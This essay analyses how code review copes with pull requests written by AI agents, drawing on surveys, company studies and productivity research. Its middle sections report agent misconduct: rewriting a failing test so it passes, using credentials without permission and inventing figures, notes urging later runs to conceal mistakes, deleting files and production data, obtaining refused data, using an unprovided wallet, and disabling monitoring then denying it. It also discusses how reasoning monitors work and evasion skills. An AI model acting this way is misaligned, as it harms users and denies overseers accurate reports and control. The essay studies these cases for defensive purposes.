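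A cap on each person's pull requests doesn't limit the total. With a cap of two, 300 outside contributors can still leave 600 pull requests in the queue. Someone can also spread submissions over hundreds of projects, a problem GitHub says it is still exploring. The cap applies only to people without permission to change the repository, so it does little for a company whose reviewers are overwhelmed by their own colleagues' pull requests.

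### Who pays for missing information

Pull requests also differ in how much work they leave for the reviewer. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests that the practitioners believed AI had largely written. Most respondents (78.2%) had reviewed at least ten of these, though they couldn't always know how closely a person had supervised the agent.

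Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a pull request looks complete but lacks a rationale, a clear scope, adequate validation or an owner to maintain the code. The postcode change could pass every test and still leave the reviewer to work out why it alters three other files and whom to call if deliveries fail. One respondent complained of submitters who treat the reviewer "as a human debugger".

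These doubts remained even when the code passed its tests. For a change meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% of respondents said they would probably accept a person's version with no further explanation, but only 19.7% said the same of an AI's. Respondents always saw the question about the human version first, and the AI question was worded slightly differently, so the real gap may be smaller.

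Respondents were more lenient than many written policies. When they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output with little effort, 55.6% said they would ask the person to show that they understood it before reviewing it. Only 12.6% said they would close a pull request that appeared to be unmodified AI output. The difference may arise because projects with more submissions need harsher rules, or because people describe themselves as more patient than they are.

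The survey also casts some doubt on using reputation to decide whose work to read. Only 23.4% of respondents said an active GitHub profile would strongly influence whether they found a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible, while 82.4% said the same of a professional response to initial feedback. Newcomers can't give that response if their pull requests are closed automatically.

### Reviewers at one large company

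Newman and colleagues studied reviewers inside a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where all four authors worked at the time. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The survey drew 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026, a response rate of 9%. The study covers AI-assisted code in general and doesn't separate background agents from interactive ones.

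Of the 322 people shown the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Part of this shift is welcome, because AI tools can clear up small problems before a person looks. But interviewees also said they had no time to read more closely. Reviewers could report the same shift whether they skip the details because a tool has checked them or because 20 more changes are waiting.

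Other answers suggest that many reviewers are in the second position. Of those who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The most common complaint was that pull requests were too large, which 47% said happened at least half the time. On thoroughness, 47% said they now fell short of what they wanted more often, and 19% said less often. Authors were more often unable to explain a change according to 49%, and less often according to 26%. Code review left 56% more mentally drained than before.

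Pull request descriptions, however, appear to have improved. Only 20% of respondents said descriptions lacked necessary context more often than before, while 47% said this happened less often. Agents usually write a description, and some people probably never did.

Automated review doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Of the respondents, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But none of four measures of AI use in review was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because those with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

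This is evidence against the idea that giving reviewers an AI assistant will be enough. A tool that saves ten minutes on each change can still leave reviewers just as far behind if the number of changes also rises. The evidence has much less bearing on Monperrus's proposal, because people at the company were still expected to review the code.

### Moving the first check to the author

Newman and colleagues asked people which strategies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The last column below divides the second figure by the first to show roughly how often people who knew a strategy put it in their top two.

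| Strategy | Used or seen used | Among the two most helpful | Chosen by those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own changes before submitting | 41% | 27% | about 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | about 72% |
| Team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | about 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | about 59% |
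| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% | about 37% |
| Team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% | about 61% |
| Team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | about 35% |

The two leading strategies both give work back to the author. Blocking large changes ranked low overall, but mainly because few people had tried it. Assigning more reviewers did poorly even among those who had seen it done. These rankings are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether any strategy saved time or caught more faults. The list also didn't include capping the number of pull requests, so the study can't show how a cap would have compared.

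When a background agent writes a change, the person who assigned the task takes the author's role of checking it. They can check it before opening a pull request if they start the session on GitHub's site, but if the task comes from an issue, a colleague may be the first person to read the code.

Requiring people to read their agents' work before they submit it also slows the agents down. Someone who needs 20 minutes to check each change can't responsibly submit 30 a day, even if the agents can write that many. The effort of producing a change used to limit how many reviewers received, and this rule partly restores that limit.

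Such choices may matter more than the tools. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a theory from a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads. They propose that agents can make software better or worse depending on a team's expertise and how it organises review. They offer this theory, which summarises what practitioners believe, for others to test.

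### What a limit throws away

The obvious objection to limits is that they discard useful work. An automatic rule will sometimes close a correct fix for a serious bug because its author is unknown. Robles and German are more worried about losses that take years to appear. People used to become maintainers by submitting code and learning from the reviews, and a project that stops accepting outside code may have nobody to take over when its maintainers leave. Users with unusual needs also can't contribute the features they need. If maintainers admit mainly people they know, the group may also become narrower.

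Supporters of limits can reply that a change isn't useful until someone has reviewed it. A correct fix at position 500 in the queue doesn't help the project, and nobody knows it is correct. In the earlier example, the maintainers read 30 pull requests a week whether they accept 40 submissions or 30. The limit only changes which ten they leave unread and lets the authors find out sooner.

The reply is convincing about how many pull requests get reviewed, but it doesn't address which ten are left out. Suppose 20 of the 40 are worth merging. If the maintainers review 30 at random, they will find 15 good ones on average. If a cap leads contributors to hold back their ten worst, the maintainers will find all 20. But if the project turns away ten strangers and eight of them had good work, only 12 good ones remain. A limit can therefore increase or reduce the useful work a project gets from the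 same hours of review, depending on how well it screens out bad pull requests and keeps good ones.

Unreviewed code also has some value. A proposed fix can show maintainers where a bug is, and users can sometimes apply it to their own copies. Projects can keep some of that value by asking for a bug report instead of code, as Ladybird does. But reports also take time to read, and since June GitHub has let projects stop outsiders from filing those too (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026).

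### Fewer, smaller or better pull requests

Capping the number of pull requests shortens the review queue but doesn't make each one easier to read. It may make them harder to read if people respond by putting more changes into each one.

A cap on the size of pull requests doesn't limit their number. An agent can split a 2,000-line change into ten parts in a few minutes, leaving reviewers with ten pull requests and the same amount of code. Splitting can still help if each part makes sense alone. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 51.0% said they would put off or skip a very large AI-written change that its author hadn't clearly divided up.

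Of these measures, only raising the quality of submissions can fix the backlog without turning anything away. If better preparation cut the average review from 30 minutes to 20, the maintainers' 15 hours would cover 45 pull requests, more than the 40 that arrive. But if authors spent an extra 20 minutes preparing each one, they would use over 13 hours to save the reviewers less than seven. That can be worthwhile in open source, where many contributors depend on a few maintainers. In a company where everyone both writes and reviews code, it is worthwhile only if the authors' checks also catch faults or make the authors better able to maintain the code.

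Quality is also harder to enforce than a limit on the number or size of pull requests. GitHub can count open pull requests automatically, and a team can set a tool to reject any change over 500 lines. But because an agent can write a convincing rationale, add tests and reply politely to comments, a reviewer may have to ask the author several questions to find out whether they understand the change.

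## What a finished pull request shows the reviewer

Even a reviewer with plenty of time has to judge an agent's work from what remains at the end, usually a diff, a description and some test results, often with a link to the session log. Someone who watched the run would also have seen what the agent tried, what it guessed and what it touched outside the project.

By reading carefully, the reviewer may catch a fault in the code, such as a pattern that accepts empty postcodes, and can stop it before anyone merges it. But if the agent deleted a customer database during the run, reviewing the pull request won't restore it.

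### What drops out between the run and the diff

A diff leaves out anything that didn't alter a file. The agent can include some of that in the description, but the session log usually covers much more.

| What the agent did | What the pull request shows | What the session log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected another approach | Nothing, unless the description mentions it | The attempt, or the agent's reasons if it wrote them down |
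| Made an assumption | Code that depends on it | The assumption, if the agent recognised it as one |
| Ran commands | Only their effects on the project's files | The commands and their output |
| Read data | Usually nothing | The files or records it opened |
| Contacted an outside service | Usually nothing | The request, and often the reply |
| Tried something that failed | The version that worked | The failures and error messages |
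| Weakened a test | The edited test and a passing result | The original test failing just before the edit |

Someone watching the run can see most of this as it happens and intervene. If the agent opened a file of real customer addresses to find sample postcodes, a programmer watching could tell it to make some up instead. The reviewer would see only a new test with a plausible postcode in it.

Assumptions are the hardest to recover afterwards, because an agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions won't record how it filled it.

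The log is more useful for spotting weakened tests. Suppose an old test checks that the checkout page rejects an empty postcode. The agent's new pattern accepts empty postcodes, so the test fails. The agent then rewrites the test to check only that the page loads, and all the tests pass. The diff includes this change, but it could easily look like routine upkeep. The log shows that the original test failed just before the agent rewrote it.

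### How accurate agents' descriptions are

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 closed pull requests from public projects with their code. About 96% of the pull requests came from Codex, Copilot and Devin, so most were probably background work. A formula scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By that measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly didn't match the code.

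The true share is probably higher. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that the formula caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, while 26% of its warnings were false alarms. Correcting for both gives about 550 mismatches (406 × 0.74 ÷ 0.55), or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 weren't a simple random sample.

Many of the mismatches were fairly harmless. The researchers classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inaccurate, and the most common problem (45.4%) was a claim about changes the agent hadn't made. Copilot had the highest rate of clear mismatches, at 8.7%, and these false claims made up 74% of its inaccurate descriptions. Copilot used to open a draft pull request before doing the work, so many of these may have been abandoned drafts that still described the plan. Gong and colleagues' advice to check that the diff isn't empty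 fits that explanation. Teams merged only eight of Copilot's 234 mismatched pull requests.

Descriptions that left out significant changes (22.0%) are more worrying, because a reviewer who trusts a short summary may skim the rest. But the reviewer can at least check such a summary against the diff. If the agent writes that it tried the checkout page in three browsers, the reviewer can't confirm that from the diff, and the formula wasn't designed to test claims like that.

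Some of OpenAI's own disclosures involve false accounts of this sort. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that had to look up earnings figures for a California county. It used credentials it had no permission to use, still couldn't find the figures, and invented some. Anyone who saw only the answer would not have known about the unauthorised access or the failed search. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents also left notes with instructions for later runs to conceal mistakes and be "transparent only if asked".

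These cases came from OpenAI's monitoring of its models, not from a sample of pull requests, so they don't show how often coding agents misreport their work. But they suggest that a reviewer shouldn't treat a description as independent evidence of what happened during the run.

### What reviewers say they need

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they review human-written and AI-written pull requests. The respondents appear to be the same people who answered the questions about reviewability debt, and their answers again cover both interactive and background use.

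| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval over a doubt they couldn't resolve in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

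Of the respondents, 65.0% said they ran or inspected tests to check difficult logic in AI-written changes, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones. But they were less willing to approve an AI-written change on the basis of passing tests. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Rahman and colleagues point out that an AI-written test can pass while leaving out the behaviour that matters or repeating a wrong assumption in the code.

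When AI wrote the change, respondents also spent less of their time on the description and gave higher priority to running the code themselves. Asked what they would most like to receive at the start, 47.7% still chose a clear statement of intent and constraints. But 35.6% chose a summary of which parts a person had edited, compared with 11.7% for human-written changes, and 33.9% chose a statement from someone who could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3%.

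People may not meet these demanding standards in practice. Reasoning through every critical case takes time, and many of the reviewers Newman and colleagues surveyed said they were already less thorough than they wanted to be. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept short code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label made no clear difference to their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Reviewers may be more suspicious of AI when answering a questionnaire than when reviewing code.

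### Whether anyone opens the session log

It isn't clear how often reviewers read session logs. GitHub links to the logs from each commit, but that doesn't mean reviewers open them. Rahman and colleagues' survey doesn't show how often they do, because none of its reported answer options was reading a session log. Half of the respondents said they asked for clarification from the person who had prompted the AI, and 20.5% said they rewrote some of the difficult logic themselves. The log might answer some of their questions with less effort, but only if they could find the relevant part.

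Better evidence that the log would be worth reading comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports how the model was tested. OpenAI compared automated monitors that saw only an agent's written reasoning, only its actions or final output, or everything. Monitors that saw the reasoning or the full record were substantially better at recognising misbehaviour than those limited to actions and outputs. A reviewer with only a pull request sees even less, because most of the actions are missing too.

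The reasoning alone was sometimes misleading. In tests with unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often treated a failure as temporary or included a plan to disclose it, but its final answer could present unverified work as finished. A reviewer would have to compare the log with the description to notice the difference.

These monitors were AI models. People may gain much less from a long log because reading thousands of lines is tedious for them. Users may also see less of the reasoning than OpenAI's monitors do.

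An agent could in principle write misleading reasoning to hide what it was doing. OpenAI tested a related skill by asking models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. At that rate, an agent would struggle to disguise a long log, but the increase is a reason to keep checking.

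### A postcode fix that passes every test

Suppose the agent changes a web shop's checkout page to accept postcodes with spaces and adds a test using SW1A 1AA. It then sends a sample order with that postcode to the delivery company's trial system, which rejects it. The agent treats the rejection as a temporary fault, tries again with an older sample order that has the postcode SW1A1AA, and gets a confirmation. It opens a pull request with four changed lines and the description "Checkout now accepts postcodes with spaces. All tests pass."

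Both sentences are true, but customers who type a space won't get their parcels. A reviewer who doesn't know the delivery company's rule has no reason to object. The only sign of the fault is the rejected order in the log.

Teams could ask agents to include more evidence in the pull request, but not all of it would help here. A test that reproduces the bug, failing on the old code and passing on the new, would only confirm that the checkout page now accepts the space.

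A list of assumptions would reveal the fault if it included "the rejected order was a temporary problem". But the agent would have to recognise that as an assumption to list it, and the agents that Trinh and colleagues tested asked about fewer than half of the gaps in their tasks.

A record of external actions would work best in this case. If the software running the sandbox saved each outside request with its reply, the reviewer would see the postcode SW1A 1AA refused and SW1A1AA accepted on neighbouring lines. The record wouldn't depend on what the agent reported. It would have to include the replies, though, because a list of network addresses would show only two visits to a system the agent was allowed to use.

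Each type of evidence also takes time to read, including on the many pull requests that have nothing wrong with them. If reading it takes *t* minutes per pull request, a share *f* of pull requests contain a fault like this one, and the evidence reveals such a fault with probability *d*, the reading time per fault caught is

*t* / (*f* × *d*).

If one pull request in 50 has such a fault (*f* = 0.02), a full log that takes ten minutes to read and always reveals the fault would require 500 minutes of reading per fault found. A list of assumptions that takes half a minute to read and reveals the fault a third of the time would require 75 minutes, and a one-minute record of external actions that always reveals it would require 50.

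These numbers are invented, and the record would not help with faults that involve no outside system. Still, the example suggests that a team should read the short record every time, and read the full log only when a change is risky or something in the short record looks odd. Eight hours is a long time to spend on one postcode error, but it may be reasonable for an error that charges customers twice.

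A team can also have software read the logs. OpenAI has a model review tens of millions of interactions with its internal coding agents, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

### Harm that happens before review

In July 2026, some developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted files on their machines. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said the company had investigated a handful of cases (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the user had given the agent full access with no sandbox or automatic review, and the agent had mistakenly deleted the user's home folder while setting up a temporary one.

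In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Ticong (2026) describes complaints from three developers, some involving live data. One developer said the damage began after the agent had finished the requested task, so a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with that agent's code.

An agent on a disposable cloud machine would do little harm by deleting the home folder, but it can still damage a live database if someone has given it the password. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, telling the model to be especially persistent makes destructive actions more likely. This is a particular concern for background work, because people who plan to be away have good reason to tell an agent to keep going.

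In another incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent took data without permission. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that in June an internal model on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. OpenAI classed the incident as critical. An automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct and did not consistently flag how the model had obtained the data. If a background agent had put the same data into a pull request, a human reviewer might have checked the figures without asking where they came from.

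The model's written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether its actions were ethical, so a monitor reading it in real time might have raised the alarm before the download was complete. Forlini describes another June incident, in which a model made a payment during a test from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. Its reasoning also included the question of whether it had permission, but OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September.

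Neither incident involved a pull request, and both happened inside OpenAI, where models may have had more freedom than a customer's coding agent would. Still, checking the result more carefully would not have undone either one. OpenAI responded mostly by changing what happens during a run. It strengthened its security controls, cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. After the file deletions, it added safeguards and steered users towards safer permission modes.

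A sandbox with no route to the customer database prevents the agent from deleting it, whatever the agent tries. Monitoring is needed when the agent must have some access to do its job. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a session. The agent doesn't wait for this review before each step, so the service is more likely to interrupt a long download than a deletion that takes a second.

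*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, most of them from METR's tests or AI companies' reports. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

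That conclusion is less certain because an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) has since reported that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it.

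Teams have good reason to store logs where the agent can't change them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep information about their agents' activity for investigators, and explains how records of tool use and written reasoning can help establish the cause of an incident. If an agent deletes something, those records can show what else it touched and which passwords the team needs to change, though they can't reverse the deletion.

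OpenAI also tells developers who use its monitoring to keep human approval for consequential actions. This brings back step approval for a few decisions, but an unattended agent then has to wait for an answer. For a job like the postcode fix, it would be simpler to give the agent a copy of the database with invented customers, so that none of its actions would need approval.

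## Whether review keeps pace with output

Suppose a team opens 30 pull requests a week and its reviewers have a total of 24 hours to read them, or 48 minutes per pull request. Then the team starts using agents, and the number of pull requests triples to 90. If the reviewers increase their total time by half, to 36 hours, they have only 24 minutes per pull request.

If a proper review takes 40 minutes, the reviewers can finish 54 changes a week, and the other 36 join the queue. The team can let the queue grow, skim changes and merge some unread, add reviewers, or submit less. Reviewing everything properly would take 60 hours a week, two and a half times what the team started with.

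In one large 2026 study, reviewers at a company that tripled its pull requests mostly read less. In another, several hundred companies put more effort into review and still had longer waits. A third large study from that year is the only one of the three that separates background agents from interactive ones, but it didn't observe reviews.

### A company that tripled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers that, within a year, AI should double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, with no limit on spending. The data don't distinguish interactive from background use. By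 the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's monthly total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, which suggests that the number of active developers grew by about half. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Hiring more developers doesn't reduce this load if the new developers open as many pull requests as everyone else.

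AI accounts for only part of the increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times after adjusting for changes across the company. Some other methods gave much smaller gains. But reviewers had to deal with the whole increase. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

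Review coverage, the share of pull requests that received any human review, fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The last two columns of the table below convert these shares into counts, based on 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end.

| Human review received | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number by April 2026 |
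|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval with no comment | about 50% | about 50% | about 50 | about 150 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People did about two-thirds more substantive reviews, those with a written comment. But nearly nine in ten of the additional pull requests received either a silent approval, with no comment, or no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

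These categories are only a rough guide to how carefully people read. A reviewer may study a change for half an hour, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, while a review with a one-word comment counts as "substantive". Still, reviewers with twice as many pull requests are unlikely to be studying each one as closely as before.

By 2026, waiting times for pull requests that received a substantive review had not returned to their earlier level. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before volume rose, about 114 hours at the peak, and around 73 hours in 2026. The equivalent figure for all merged pull requests peaked at 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026 because more work was skipping substantive review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through automated review and automatic approval.

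When people did review AI-authored changes, the reviews took longer. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and received 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have been more thorough, or they may have had to keep switching between reviews.

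He and colleagues found no clear sign that more faults got through. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the seven days after merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than with repairs in particular.

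Counts of reverts and follow-up fixes could miss many faults. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change, and a repair by a colleague didn't count as a follow-up fix. With AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were clearing up old bugs or repairing new ones. They also had no data on outages. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that there may be drawbacks their data can't show.

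### Slower reviews at hundreds of companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They measured how companies changed after adopting coding agents, compared with companies that adopted later or not at all. This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed in similar ways without the agents. They think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials delay adoption by different amounts at different companies.

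The estimates changed noticeably between the 4 August and 14 November versions. Woodruff (2026) describes the later version in detail in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Change in lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Change in pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
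| Change in resolved issues | Small, not statistically significant | +13.7%, borderline |

Resolved issues are the best measure of finished work in the table, because companies usually close an issue once the code is live. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%, but by November their central estimate was 13.7%. Agents may have become more useful during the extra five months, or the change in the set of companies may have affected the result. In both versions, finished work rose much less than code did, but the size of the rise in finished work is still uncertain.

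The November version also found that pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval. They waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Each change received 38.6% more comments. The August version also reported that a larger share of changes needed revision.

Chen and Stratton estimate that the companies' labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while their labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Two days before he wrote about the study, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a large increase in code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew the claim after reading these results.

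Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, and the estimated change was slightly below zero. Jellyfish had earlier concluded from a preliminary version covering 500 companies that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Pull requests rose by a third, so there were fewer bug reports per pull request, but this may not mean the code had fewer bugs. Finished work rose by only 13.7%, so much of the extra code may not have reached users, who can't report bugs in code they never ran.

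Bug reports are also a poor measure of how serious the faults are. Woodruff points out that the study has no data on outages. Chen and Stratton did interview 21 people, and one engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits. The engineer's company now requires a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code.

Woodruff takes the gap between pull requests and finished work as a sign that reviewers are catching bad changes and sending them back. The extra comments and revisions fit this view. But part of the gap could be good changes that are still waiting, or issues that now take several pull requests to resolve. To find out, someone would have to follow individual pull requests and record which ones reviewers rejected and why.

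### Why one company read less

Despite their different headlines, both studies found that review took longer when a person looked at AI-assisted work. The main difference is that the company studied by He and colleagues also let many more changes through with little or no human attention.

A simple explanation is that its output grew much faster. In the opening example, each pull request had 48 minutes of reviewers' time. If pull requests rose by 35.7% and review labour by 43.4%, as in Chen and Stratton's November estimates, each pull request would have about 51 minutes. If pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, each pull request would have about 23 minutes, assuming reviewers worked the same hours as before. With 51 minutes, a company can keep reading everything, but with 23 it can't unless reviewers work much faster or give up other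 work.

The typical company is probably closer to the first position. Kerner reports that half of respondents to the LeadDev survey said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, which for many of them is well short of doubling. But the fast-growing company may be an early example of what others will face. Its developers' output kept rising as they used AI more, while Chen and Stratton averaged over companies at different stages of adoption.

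Waiting times can rise even when total review labour keeps up with output, because reviewers aren't interchangeable. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. If only two people understand the payment system, extra review time elsewhere in the company won't shorten their queue. New staff need time to learn the code, and they may learn it more slowly if agents write most of it.

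Incentives may also have made a difference. The fast-growing company judged its progress by the number of merged pull requests, so a reviewer who held one back was working against the target. Because the target applied to everyone from the same date, He et al. couldn't isolate its effect on review. Woodruff suspects that companies paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, which would make Chen and Stratton's results look better than average.

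The measurements differ too. He and colleagues excluded comments by automated reviewers, which made up about half of all comments at their company. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of companies had adopted automated reviewers. People still did most of the reviewing and commenting there, but automated comments could account for some of the 38.6% rise. Longer review times are also weak evidence of stricter review, because a reviewer can leave a pull request half-reviewed for a day while doing something else. The extra revisions reported in August are better evidence, though worse code would also need more revisions.

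### How much of the extra code reaches users

Demirer and colleagues used public GitHub data to study more than 100,000 developers, and estimated the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and background agents separately. For autocomplete and interactive agents, they matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

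The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of developers' earlier activity.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Background agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | Not measured |

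The study's best-known results are the column totals, a cumulative rise of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. A release is a packaged, usually numbered version of a program that people can install.

The 741% rise in lines is the figure for interactive agents, but Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026) attributes it to autonomous agents, and Quartz (2026) to "the latest AI coding tools". Background agents had an estimated effect of 658%, and the study didn't measure their effect on releases. The cumulative 30% figure for releases therefore excludes background agents and can't show that their work fails to reach users.

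The figures for background agents include only work that the agents submitted themselves. If a developer delegates a change they would otherwise have written, the agent's total rises and the developer's own output falls. Demirer and colleagues would then overestimate the effect of background agents and underestimate that of interactive ones, so their estimate of the combined effect is more reliable than their separate estimates.

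The releases figure also covers a much smaller group. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues needed developers who had published at least one release in the weeks before adoption. In the samples of agent adopters, about 12% of the developers in the commit analysis met that requirement.

Review may not be the cause of the drop from commits to releases. Many public projects have only one developer, so nobody else reviews the work. That person may be short of time for testing, design or deciding what to build. Some programs don't need more frequent releases, however much code their developers write.

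Company data show a similar build-up of unfinished work. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automated test and build runs at CircleCI, which sells this service. Between the first quarter of 2026 and August, daily activity rose 40% on feature branches, where developers work on changes before merging them, but only 17% on main branches. Part of the gap could come from agents running the tests more often for each change. The figures mix interactive and background use.

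Even released software may not be of much use to anyone. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly stable, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find and try twice as many.

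### Why more code runs into a ceiling

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through several stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with more effort, such as a person's time spent reviewing it. Suppose the earlier stage starts producing *A* times as much, but the effort available at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

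[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The number *θ* measures how strongly a stage's output responds to the amount of code it receives. If *θ* is 0.5, a 1% increase in incoming code initially raises the stage's output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. When *σ* is below 1, code and human effort are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

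Demirer and colleagues' best estimate of *σ* is about 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and agents triple the number of pull requests, the sum inside the brackets is 0.5/27 + 0.5, or about 0.519. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.24, so output at the next stage rises by 24%. If the number of pull requests grew without limit, the first term would shrink to zero and output would rise by only 26%, so tripling them already brings almost all the benefit that extra code can provide.

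Their best estimate of *θ* is higher, at about 0.75. With that value, tripling the input raises output by 53%. Unlimited input raises it by 59%, a higher ceiling than the lower *θ* gives but still close to the gain from tripling.

Output rises much more if reviewers also spend 50% more time, as in the opening example. With *θ* at 0.5, the same model gives (0.5/3³ + 0.5/1.5³)^(−1/3), or about 1.82, a rise of 82%. Without the extra pull requests, the added review time would have raised output by only 16%. A team that has just adopted agents may therefore gain more from an extra hour of review than it did before.

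The model fits the autocomplete data fairly well. Starting from the 228% rise in lines, it predicts increases of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured). It comes close to these five results with two adjustable numbers, though Demirer and colleagues chose those numbers to fit the same results.

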